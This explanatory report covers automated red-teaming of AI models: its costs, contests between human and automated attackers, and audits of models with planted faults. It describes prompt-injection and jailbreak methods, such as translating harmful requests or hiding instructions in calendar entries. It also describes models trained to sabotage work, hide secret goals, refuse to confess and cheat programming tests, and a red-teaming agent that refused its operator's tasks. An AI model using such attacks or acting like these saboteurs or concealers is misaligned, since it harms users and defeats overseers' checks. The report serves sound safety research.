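# Automated red-teaming before AI model release: what it costs, what it finds and who should run it

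## What automated red-teaming is and how to count its cost

Automated red-teaming uses AI systems to probe another AI system for unsafe behaviour, usually so that the developer can fix the failures before release. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, to find its weaknesses before others do. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to US military simulations of the Cold War in the 1960s. In these simulations, a red team represented the Soviet Union and a blue team represented the United States, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). The term spread to computer security, where it refers to exercises that model an attacker. A 2023 US executive order applied it to AI, defining it as a "structured testing effort" to find weak points, often under controlled conditions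 and together with the developer.

For most of that history people did the attacking. In automated red-teaming, an AI system called the tester model writes probes and runs them on the model under test, called the target model. OpenAI calls its tester an attacker, and Anthropic calls the one in its tool Petri an auditor. Usually a judge model then reads the transcript of each test and scores whether a failure occurred. Automation is attractive because it can run many tests at a low price. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), of the IT company Infosys, write in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that it "significantly reduces time and cost". Whether it does depends on what one counts, and flagged transcripts are a poor guide even though they are the easiest thing to count.

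### Benchmarks, capability evaluations and audits

A benchmark gives every model the same fixed list of questions or tasks so that their scores can be compared. A red team looks for failures that nobody has written down yet, and it adapts each probe to the model's last reply. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinction, using fixed suites for comparison and scoring red-teaming on measures such as unique validated vulnerabilities per unit of time.

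When people report red-teaming results as a percentage, they usually give the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the target fails. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft, shows that these two ways of counting can give very different results. Suppose a harmful request gets through once in a hundred attempts, an attack success rate of 1% per attempt. One published method sampled 392 replies to each request and picked out the most promising one. With that many tries, the same request to the same model would succeed at least once 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore distinguish red-teaming that claims to measure something from red-teaming as an "existence proof", which shows that a failure is possible but not how often it happens.

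A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as finding a flaw in a program or planning a laboratory procedure. Success is not necessarily a fault. A model may be able to explain how to make a poison and still refuse every request to do so. A capability evaluation tests for that ability, while a red team tries to get past the refusal. Practitioners have not always distinguished the two. Feffer and colleagues reviewed six exercises, five at AI companies and one at the hacker convention DEF CON, and found that some early "red-teaming" was open-ended exploration of what a base model could do.

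An audit of a company's practices checks whether staff ran the tests they promised, kept records and acted on the results. Feffer and colleagues repeat a warning from the older security literature that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that people who mistake it for one may share less about possible vulnerabilities. This is plausible, because staff who expect to be judged have a reason to hide the weak spots that a red team needs them to point out.

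### The testing loop

A round begins when someone chooses a scenario, often written as a seed instruction, a short description of a situation that the tester model turns into a full test. An invented example is "The target keeps a firm's books and discovers that a manager has hidden a loss." The tester model then plays the manager, and perhaps the firm's email system, and presses the target over one exchange or dozens. Some probes use prompt injection, text that makes a model follow instructions its developer or user did not authorise. This text may be in a web page or document that the target reads as part of its work.

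The judge model scores the finished transcript and flags apparent failures. Its mistakes can make one model look worse than another that fails equally often. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each fail half the time, and the judge is right on 80% of the replies from each. The measured failure rate can still be 60% for the first model and 46% for the second, because the judge's mistakes are mostly false alarms on the first and missed failures on the second.

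A person reads the transcripts that the judge flagged and discards the false alarms. This review can catch failures the judge missed only if the person also samples transcripts the judge passed. Someone then groups the real failures by cause and removes the repeats. The failures left are the distinct confirmed failures, and their number matters most for cost.

The developer then tries a fix, such as more training, a filter or a change to the model's standing instructions, and repeats the loop on a new checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training). The second round matters because a fix can fail, or can block one wording of a request but not another. Finding no problems in that round is weaker evidence that the fix worked if the target model has evaluation awareness, meaning it recognises a test and behaves differently because of it.

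### Origins, 2022 to 2024

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), working at DeepMind, described the core of this loop in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One language model writes test questions, the target answers them, and a classifier (here, a model trained to recognise offensive text) sorts the answers. Until then, developers had relied on people to write the tests, and Perez and colleagues argued that the expense limited the number and variety of tests.

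The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also served as the tester, generating half a million questions from a prompt that was little more than the heading of a list of questions to ask someone. The classifier flagged 3.7% of the chatbot's replies, or 18,444, as offensive. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the tester for each offensive reply it drew out, and the rate rose about tenfold, to more than 40%. But the questions became repetitive, with 78% containing the word "invisible", because the tester had learned to keep asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

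The method also found things that people had missed. Of the 100 phrases most closely tied to offensive replies, 37 did not appear in a collection of conversations by paid human adversaries. In another test, the chatbot gave out phone numbers in 3,206 of 100,000 replies, and some of the numbers belonged to real people. Perez and colleagues nonetheless recommended the method as a complement to manual testing. They advised treating the classifier's flags only as candidates for further checking when it raises many false alarms.

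OpenAI published two papers on red-teaming on 21 November 2024, one about human testers and one about automated methods. The first, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), explains why the company brings in outside testers. They find new risks and ways around existing safeguards. They also know fields such as medicine or regional politics, and their independence makes the results easier to trust. Testers of GPT-4o, which can speak, found it imitating the user's voice. The paper also describes this work as "resource intensive" in time and money. OpenAI therefore turns the prompts that human testers write into tests it can repeat quickly and cheaply.

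The companion paper, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), addresses the "invisible" problem by splitting red-teaming into two steps. First, a language model lists many different goals for an attack. Then reinforcement learning trains a tester to reach them, with an extra reward for attacks unlike the ones it has already tried. With GPT-4 Turbo as the target, ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in 96% of attempts but scored 0.02 for variety. Plain prompting succeeded in 1% of attempts and scored 0.24. The full method succeeded in 79% and scored 0.14.

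Those success rates count attacks that a general content filter judged successful. The versions of the method that reward variety achieved the goal set for each attack in 3% of attempts. The paper also describes a risk that remains whichever filter is used. A tester rewarded by an automated judge may learn to fool the judge, in which case its successes provide no information about the target.

In *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), which announced both papers, OpenAI said it was keeping both methods because people contribute diverse examples and attacks, while automation contributes scale. On their own, automated testers had tended to repeat known tactics or invent new ones that did not work. Ahmad and colleagues added that better automation would free human testers for the areas where their time is most valuable.

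### Cost per distinct confirmed failure

Neither OpenAI's reasons nor DeepMind's came with a price per failure. That was normal: Feffer and colleagues found complete monetary costs in none of their six cases. A figure that allows people and machines to be compared has to cover the whole campaign and divide by the failures a developer can act on:

*Cost per distinct confirmed failure = (setup + runs × price per run + flagged transcripts × review time × wage) ÷ distinct confirmed failures*

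Setup covers work such as writing seed instructions, building the simulated surroundings and tuning the judge. A run is one complete test, and its cost comes mostly from operating the three models. Review time is how long a person needs to check one flagged transcript. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro use a very similar formula for finding security flaws in software, a neighbouring field, and insist that the cost of producing a finding includes checking it.

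In this invented example, a human team charges $40,000 and finds 20 distinct failures. An automated campaign makes 5,000 runs at $1 each, and the judge flags 400 transcripts. A reviewer paid $100 an hour spends 15 minutes on each flagged transcript. The tester reports every real failure five times.

| | Human team | Automated, one flag in four real | Automated, one flag in eight real |
|---|---|---|---|
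| Setup | – | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Runs | – | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Review | – | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | $40,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Distinct confirmed failures | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Cost of each | $2,000 | $1,250 | $2,500 |

The automated campaign has the lower total in both columns but costs less per real failure in only one. Computing, which gets cheaper every year, has the least effect on that figure. Halving the price of a run would lower it from $1,250 to $1,125, while halving the share of flags that are real would double it. Automation costs less per real failure than this human team as long as at least about one flag in six is real. Repeated findings raise the cost as much as false alarms do. If the automated tester kept using one trick and reported each failure twenty times, 100 real flags would amount to only five distinct failures, at $5,000 each.

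Software security provides real figures for comparison. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 searched the Firefox browser's code, and the company submitted 112 reports, of which 22 proved to be vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that checking the reports alone would cost between $5,600 and $56,000, if each took an expert half an hour to two hours at $100 to $250 an hour. They offer this range as a sensitivity check because nobody published the actual hours.

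The popular figure of less than $50 for finding a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD covers only the successful run by Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model. That run was one of a thousand, which together cost just under $20,000, and nobody could have known beforehand which one would succeed. If the campaign's "several dozen" findings numbered between 24 and 48, the average cost per finding was about $417 to $833, excluding the cost of anyone's time for checking.

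The formula counts trivial and grave failures equally, and it omits both the failures that the campaign missed and the cost of repairs. A human team and a machine may also find the same number of failures but different ones, as the 37 missing phrases in DeepMind's experiment suggest. Finding failures more cheaply with automation therefore doesn't show that a developer can do without human testers.

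### Fixed cost, marginal cost and total spending

The operator pays for setup once (a fixed cost) and for runs and review with every test (marginal costs). In the invented example, using the same tool on the next checkpoint would cost $15,000, or $750 per failure if it found another 20 distinct failures. Using the human team again would cost most of the original $40,000. Automation therefore suits an organisation that tests often, because it can spread the setup cost over many checkpoints. An outside evaluator with one week of access to one model gets much less from the same investment, unless someone else has already built the tool.

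Preparation can also lower the marginal cost. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) describes AI systems attacking a practice computer network. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $3.63 per confirmed finding when it ran inside a purpose-built program that organised its work, and $8.26 when the researchers prompted it directly. The direct approach cost more partly because some of the money went on false findings. The network was deliberately vulnerable, so the dollar amounts would not carry over to a well-defended target.

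More runs on the same target bring diminishing returns. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026), a test of how well AI systems find flaws in the logic of business software, raised its standard limits of 20 minutes and $5 per attempt. The systems succeeded eight times in 160 scheduled attempts, but five of those successes fell within the standard limits, so the larger budget added only three.

Cheaper tests can still raise total spending, because people run more of them. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports that automated attacks cost roughly $0.30 to $0.60 a run. It points out that an organisation used to a single penetration test (an authorised attempt to break into a system) could run a hundred and report a rate with a margin of error. It recommends at least 30 runs for every pairing of model and target.

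One full pass through *Discovery or Memorization?* takes 1,584 attempts and costs up to $7,920. Running the attempts in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the bill. In the invented example, a developer that replaced its one human campaign with automated tests of ten checkpoints would spend $160,000, four times as much as before, even if every checkpoint yielded 20 new failures at an average of $800 each. The tests might be worth the money, much of which would go to reviewers. Pesoli and colleagues expect a similar problem in software security, where a large number of cheap reports would leave too few people to check them and make repairs.

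### Possible operators

The operator is the organisation that runs the red-teaming tool and decides what it looks for, which also affects what the money buys. The developer is the obvious candidate because it has the checkpoints and can make the repairs. OpenAI, for example, keeps its tester model, GPT-Red, in-house. A rival developer could also be the operator, since it has comparable expertise, but it has a commercial interest in the result. Another candidate is an independent evaluator, an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety work. A shared tool such as Petri, which Anthropic handed to a nonprofit, can spare the evaluator some of the setup. Independent evaluators who work inside the developer, with access like an employee's, are called embedded evaluators. The operator could also be a government body.

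Feffer and colleagues found no agreement on who should do the work. They argue that an internal team has a conflict of interest and may never recommend blocking a release. An external team might recommend it, but often has no power to enforce the recommendation. All six exercises they reviewed revealed problematic or risky behaviour, and none led to a decision to withhold the model.

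## Contests between human and automated red-teamers

The organisation running the tests has to divide the work between people and programs. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare the two on the same targets. Each side won some of these contests, and differences in the rules explain much of the variation in results.

### Typed attacks and scripts on Crucible

The largest comparison comes from Crucible, a free website where the security company Dreadnode hosts hacking puzzles. In a typical puzzle, the participant must get a language model to reveal a secret string. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 puzzles between February 2024 and March 2025. Participants could type into a chat window or write a program to send messages.

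Participants who used a program on a puzzle eventually solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. These rates count each pairing of a participant with a puzzle once. The success rate across all individual attempts was 1.97%. Participants used programs in only 347 pairings, about 5% of the total. They succeeded in 76.9% of the pairings where they used programs alone and in 63.1% of the 187 where they also worked by hand.

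"Automated" here means that a program sent the messages, whether or not an AI system wrote them. Mulla and colleagues inferred this from the pace and content of the messages, partly using two language models, and think they mislabelled some regular human typing as automated.

Participants chose their own method, so the gap may partly reflect who they were. Those who wrote attack programs may have been more skilled or persistent than the average participant, which would raise the programs' success rate. But participants had little reason to automate a puzzle they could solve in two minutes, so they used programs more on hard puzzles, which would lower that rate. The data are not enough to separate the two effects.

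The same choice makes the speed figures harder to interpret. Successful manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes, and automated ones took 11.6. The paper describes manual work as 5.2 times faster, although the ratio of these medians is nearly eight. Timing began with a participant's first attempt, so it excluded any time spent writing a program before then.

Programs had a higher success rate than people working by hand on 25 of the 30 puzzles. People did better on the other five, but very few participants had automated those. Mulla and colleagues say people are better at creative reasoning. In one example, a participant obtained the secret on the twelfth attempt by presenting the request as a game. In another, a program got into a hidden database table on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have given up. Programs were not always faster at systematic exploration, which the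 paper generally considers one of their strengths. On one such puzzle, people took 3.9 minutes and programs took 25.8.

### A prize contest that people won

People did better than automated attackers in a study later in 2025 by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its own safety rules). The creators of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, often after trying only a fixed list of known ones. Automated attacks that adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against one, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

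They also held an online contest with 40 challenges, more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text that a simulated office assistant would come across in its work, such as in a message or a calendar entry. They tried to make the assistant do something its user had not asked for, such as emailing a stranger. They could watch the assistant's reasoning and actions, revise the text and try again. Between them, the participants beat every challenge.

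Nasr and colleagues compared the participants with an automated search on 29 of the scenarios. In the search, one language model wrote candidate texts, a second scored them from 1 to 10, and the first used the results to write new ones, with up to 800 queries to the target. The search succeeded in 69% of these scenarios, and the participants succeeded in all of them.

The participants had an advantage because a scenario counted as a human success if anyone beat it. Hundreds of people may have tried, whereas the search ran only once. The best individual succeeded in 75% of the scenarios. Only two other people attempted all 29, and both did worse than the search. Most individual submissions failed. In the challenge built around a defence called MELON, between 0% and 2.4% succeeded, depending on the model. A developer that hired three competent testers could not count on matching the results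 of a crowd of 500.

Nasr and colleagues attribute the human result to creativity and a sense of context. Variety probably mattered too. Their automated search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and at a glance they saw no strategy in its output that was new to the literature or the internet. They expect several independent runs would have done better. Another of their automated attacks earned a high score by repeating a phrase many times so that the target would echo it, which revealed nothing about the defence. They checked all the successful attacks by hand to rule out such cases.

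The result dates from the time of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, and the search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks. A newer model might write better ones. OpenAI has since compared its own automated tester, GPT-Red, with people.

Humans did not win every contest in that period. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* reports that an automated search found 47 validated vulnerabilities in GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, while human experts found 12 with the same number of queries. The researchers had built the automated system themselves, and the scoring suited it by rewarding the discovery of many different weaknesses rather than success against every scenario in a defended set. That scoring is closer to what a developer needs from a red team. The same number of queries does not mean the same cost, however, because a person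 may think for ten minutes between attempts, while a program barely pauses.

### One operator and 674 attacks

In both contests, people set up the automated attacks. Dreadnode has since automated much of that work too. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes instructions in ordinary language. The operator types what to test, and the agent chooses the attacks, runs them, scores the replies and writes a report.

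Dheekonda and colleagues had a single operator, who wrote no code, use the agent against Llama Scout, a Meta model. The 68 goals ranged from malicious code to a biased job advertisement. The agent completed 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 trials, in about three hours. The researchers report an attack success rate of 85% and conclude that their method reduces weeks of work to hours.

The 85% success rate seems to include 152 replies that the judge classed as refusals. It matches the 573 "findings" among the 674 attacks, but the same results list only 401 full successes (59.5%) and 20 partial ones. The remaining 152 findings exactly match the number rated low in severity. Without them, the rate is about 62%. The attacks averaged ten per goal, and Dheekonda and colleagues do not say how many distinct failures the 401 successes represent.

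The same model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, wrote the attacks and judged the results. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, and their software lets a person correct the scores. If a reviewer spent 15 minutes on each finding, as in the invented example earlier, checking all 573 would take 143 hours, nearly fifty times as long as the campaign.

The comparison with "weeks" has no measured baseline because no human experts worked on the same goals. Dheekonda and colleagues add that a test using all their attacks and harm categories would take days. The target, Llama Scout, was also an easy one. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* points out that it is a mid-size open model from April 2025, so success against it is weak evidence about current frontier systems. Dheekonda told the publication that skilled people still outperform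 the agent at long chains of reasoning, social engineering that depends on context, and kinds of attack with few past examples to learn from.

He also reported that the agent sometimes refused to do the work because its underlying model treated the operator's request as harmful, a problem human teams rarely have. The team chose the Moonshot model because the most safety-trained models decline to write tests on self-harm or on chemical and biological weapons. An operator may therefore have to use a less cautious tester for the harms that matter most, or arrange special access to a stronger one.

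The paper printed some of Llama Scout's harmful replies, including malicious code and steps for making dangerous chemicals. Dheekonda said he "had not coordinated disclosure with Meta prior to publication", according to Help Net Security, and had not checked whether later versions of the model fixed the problems. He said the work was mainly for awareness and research, and argued that the attack techniques were already public. That is a reasonable defence of publishing the methods but a weaker one for publishing the harmful replies, and it does not explain why he could not have warned Meta first. Advance notice takes little effort, and an outside operator needs a rule for giving it because it cannot fix the model itself.

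### Harms missing from the list

Each of these contests began with a definition of failure. On Crucible it was usually a leaked secret, in the prize contest an unauthorised action, and in Dreadnode's trial one of 68 goals. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that such comparisons measure how efficiently an attacker searches a fixed list. They cannot show whether the list includes the harms that real users will meet. On this view, an organisation would be wrong to drop its human testers because programs search faster.

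Gaikwad cites precedents from banking and medicine. For years cryptographers judged systems by their mathematics, but a 1993 survey of cash machine fraud found that thieves had almost always exploited faulty installation or careless procedures instead. In medicine, manufacturers calibrated blood oxygen monitors mostly on light-skinned people, and a 2020 study found that the monitors missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. In both cases the tests worked for what they covered, and more of the same testing would not have exposed the problem.

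To see whether something similar happens with AI, Gaikwad used software to translate harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard English-language benchmark, into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave unsafe replies to none of the 75 requests in English and to 35 of the 375 in the other languages (9.3%). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0013). Of the 35 unsafe replies, 24 were to requests that include a passage of context, which made up a third of the total. The test took about two hours on a laptop.

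The numbers are small, and an automated judge scored every reply. No Yoruba speaker checked the six replies behind that language's 24% failure rate on requests with context. Some of the gap may come from poor translation or from the judge's errors in these languages. But Gaikwad also cites supporting evidence from MM-ART, an automated method that found up to 195% more safety failures in long conversations in other languages than in single exchanges in English.

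Both results support only part of the argument. They show that English tests miss failures in other languages, but programs found those failures as soon as someone told them to use those languages. Dreadnode's agent also included translation among its techniques. The operator decides which languages to test and can easily add one that was left out. Gaikwad's test also kept HarmBench's list of harms and changed only the wording, so it could not reveal a harm missing from that list.

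Harms that depend on local knowledge are harder to add. A slang term, a religious insult or a rumour about an election may mean nothing to an English-speaking developer, and translation can remove the detail that makes it dangerous. UbuntuGuard, another project that Gaikwad cites, used test questions written by 155 African specialists and found that English-centred benchmarks overstated how safe models were in other languages. DeepMind's 2022 tester found things that people had missed, but its developers had already chosen offence as the harm to look for.

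A developer might instead wait for user complaints and add each new harm to the list. Gaikwad accepts that this works to some extent, and notes that an earlier study got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time using languages other than English. The drop to 9.3% is only suggestive, because the models and methods differ. But databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news, so they are less likely to include harms to people elsewhere.

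Gaikwad also says the central claim would be refuted if a program limited to an English-centred list of harms found local harms as often as testers who know the place. None of the contests made that comparison. For now, the case for human testers from outside the developer's culture rests on plausible history and a few studies of language. That case is still strong enough to justify paying such testers to write part of the list, which a program can then search.

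### The effect of instructions

Even with an agreed list, the wording of the instructions affects what a red team finds. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a much larger follow-up to Feffer's 2024 review, covers 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. Some instructions only asked testers to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single risk and defined each kind of harm. Many reports never disclosed their instructions.

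They then ran an experiment that varied only the instructions. Starting from five sets of instructions that organisations had written for human testers, they produced 45 versions covering three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail. One tester model turned each version into 100 attacks and tried them on five open models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results. Another model judged the replies.

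| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate (share of attacks) |
|---|---|
| With examples of harmful behaviour | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions | 18.7% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |

Giving more detail about the risk did not reliably raise the success rate. Instructions that named only a broad kind of harm succeeded 18.3% of the time, those with a subcategory 16.1%, and those with one specific harm 17.3%. On GLM-5.2, the largest open model in the test, asking for a specific physical harm instead of physical harm in general reduced the success rate from 13.9% to 5.3%, apparently because the model has strong safeguards against well-known dangers. Overall, changing the kind of harm altered the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for changing the target model.

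If the choice of harm matters nearly as much as the choice of model, a low failure rate may reflect the tester's instructions as well as the model's safety. Feffer and colleagues conclude that operators should publish their instructions, or at least describe them, because otherwise nobody can interpret or compare the results. This applies to any developer that rewrites the tester's instructions between checkpoints and then reports a falling failure rate.

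The findings about length, examples and definitions are less secure than those about the kind of harm. The experiment had only five original sets of instructions, and all versions of a set shared its examples and definitions, so some other quality of a set, such as its tone, could have produced the difference. The experiment also had no human participants, so it cannot show that people respond to wording in the same way. Incentives probably influence people too. The contest run by Nasr and colleagues gave higher scores to shorter attacks, which encouraged participants to trim a working attack rather than look for a different failure.

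### The cost terms that the contests measured

None of these studies gives enough information to calculate a cost per distinct confirmed failure. They measured attempts and success in detail but did not report most of the major costs.

| Study | Setup | Runs | Human review | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mulla and colleagues | Coding before the first attempt left out | Attempts and time, no price | Little needed, since the secret string proves success | Puzzles solved |
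| Nasr and colleagues | No price | Queries, no price; $20,000 in prizes for people | Done by hand, hours not given | Scenarios broken |
| *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming* | No price | Equal queries, no price | No price | 47 against 12, validated |
| Dheekonda and colleagues | No code for the operator; cost of building the tool left out | 7,727 trials in three hours, no price | Possible, but no hours given | 573 findings, repeats included |

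The prize money is a poor measure of what human red-teaming costs. It came to $500 per challenge, but most participants received nothing. If 500 people had each spent four hours on the contest at $50 an hour, their labour would have cost $100,000. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a larger contest with the UK's AI Security Institute. AI developers paid for part of the $171,800 prize pool. That figure leaves out the time Institute staff spent reviewing all the appeals by hand.

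Review can take up much of that time. At GRT 2, a public red-teaming event, judges spent an entire weekend assessing every report by hand, according to *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET considers automation useful for exercises with clear limits, but expects organisations to keep needing specialists because people often disagree about what counts as a harm.

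The nearest price comparison for automated red-teaming again comes from network security. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reports that two versions of an AI agent called ARTEMIS found similar numbers of vulnerabilities, but one cost $18.21 an hour to run and the other $59. The more expensive version cost almost as much as the average American penetration tester, who earns $125,034 a year, or about $60 an hour. The $59 covers only the fees for using the models, not human review.

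## Tests on models with faults planted in them

A red team that reports 20 failures may have found nearly all of a model's problems or only a few. Nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real model, so neither the count nor the cost formula shows how many the team missed.

To measure how well a tool finds faults, researchers train a known fault into a model and see whether a tester who hasn't been told about it can find it. The share of planted faults that a tool finds is its detection rate. These models are called model organisms, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

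An early example was Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The company trained a model to pursue a secret goal, getting high scores from the automated scorer used in its training, and asked four teams that did not know the goal to investigate. Three found it. But four attempts are too few to give a reliable success rate, and a team cannot repeat the test once it knows the goal.

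### Anthropic's auditing agents

In July 2025 Anthropic gave the same kind of work to AI agents, which researchers can restart from scratch as often as they like. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three of these agents, each with a different job.

The investigator studies one model in depth by talking to it, searching the training data and using tools that examine the model's internal activity. It found the secret goal from the earlier contest in 13% of attempts. It often settled on an early idea and stopped looking for others. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

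That is a large gain, but smaller than many independent runs could produce. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, four runs would have a 43% chance of at least one success. The investigators probably shared some blind spots, or the agent combining their findings overlooked some correct answers. Anthropic had used this contest while developing the investigator, so the success rate may be lower on an unfamiliar model.

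The evaluation agent receives a description of a behaviour and builds a test for it. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished a model with the planted behaviour from one without it. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

The red-teaming agent is closest to the testing loop described earlier. Nobody tells it what to look for, and it holds hundreds of conversations with the target in parallel. It uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. With only ten faults in the test, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 35% to 93%.

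### A blind test of a release audit

Anthropic later tested the audit it runs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They added two harmless versions for comparison. Anthropic's internal version of Petri, an automated tester, produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

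Bowman classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three sabotaging models and below 50% for the two harmless ones. The automated tester's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three. Its scores for individual transcripts had almost always flagged the sabotage by the other two, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid that evidence. Bowman found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

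The harmless versions were part of the problem because they misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. Treutlein and colleagues say the automated tester would have caught all three saboteurs if they had been compared with the released Sonnet 4.5. However, the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and one model wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotage. The result supports paying for human review, but it provides little evidence about a model that conceals its aims.

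### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, on models trained to keep their faults secret. The researchers planted 14 faults in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The faults include flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each fault in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models in all.

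The training against confession was necessary. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, without it, models trained on documents admitted their fault on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on demonstrations did so on about 9%. The more effective method of training against confession reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, examined each target 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could always chat with the target. It ended each run by listing up to ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

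| Tools available to the investigator | Runs that identified the fault |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and batches of plain text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat and batches in which the target writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and batches in which the tester supplies the start of the reply | 51.6% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and an adjustment to the target's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

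In the three most successful set-ups, another model wrote the batches of 20 or 100 prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with chat alone. It never used text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Some tools made matters worse by giving it false leads. The honesty adjustment, for instance, led targets to report faults they did not have.

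White-box tools, which read or change a model's internal activity, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. They lowered it by three or four percentage points on models that had undergone the stronger training against confession.

The investigator easily found faults that show in almost every reply, such as flattery and self-promotion, but it often missed faults that appear only in particular situations. One model praised everything that Anthropic researchers showed it and treated everybody else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting with the model, because it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. When the target model wrote the user's messages itself, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then found the fault in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models trained less strongly against confessing.

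The investigator missed other faults even though it had clear evidence of them. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that merely passed the tests. A white-box tool pointed to programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking an explanation is easier than thinking of the right one.

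The hardest models had learned their fault from demonstrations and then received the stronger training against confessing it. The average success rate on these models was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. The success rate is generous, because AuditBench counts an investigator as successful even if it lists ten faults and gets only one right, while a developer would have to check all ten.

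The best newer result comes from *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which describes an add-on that trains a model to report behaviours it has learned. The add-on succeeded 59% of the time on AuditBench, compared with 53% for the next-best method in the same comparison. The lead may be smaller, because Sheshadri and colleagues corrected a flaw in some of their training data, reran every experiment and now report 58% for their best tool.

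### Bloom

The tools in AuditBench search for an unknown fault. A developer that already knows which behaviour worries it needs to measure how often the behaviour occurs. Bloom, which Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, released in December 2025, automates that job. The operator describes a behaviour in writing and can add sample transcripts. Bloom then works in four stages:

1. **Understanding.** A model works out what the description covers and how the behaviour might appear.
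2. **Ideation.** It writes detailed scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and instructions for the target.
3. **Rollout.** A tester model acts out the scenarios with the target, playing the user and any software the target tries to use.
4. **Judgment.** A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and another model writes a report on the whole set.

The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues say they needed only a few days to build tests of four behaviours, including sabotage and self-preservation, and run them on 16 models.

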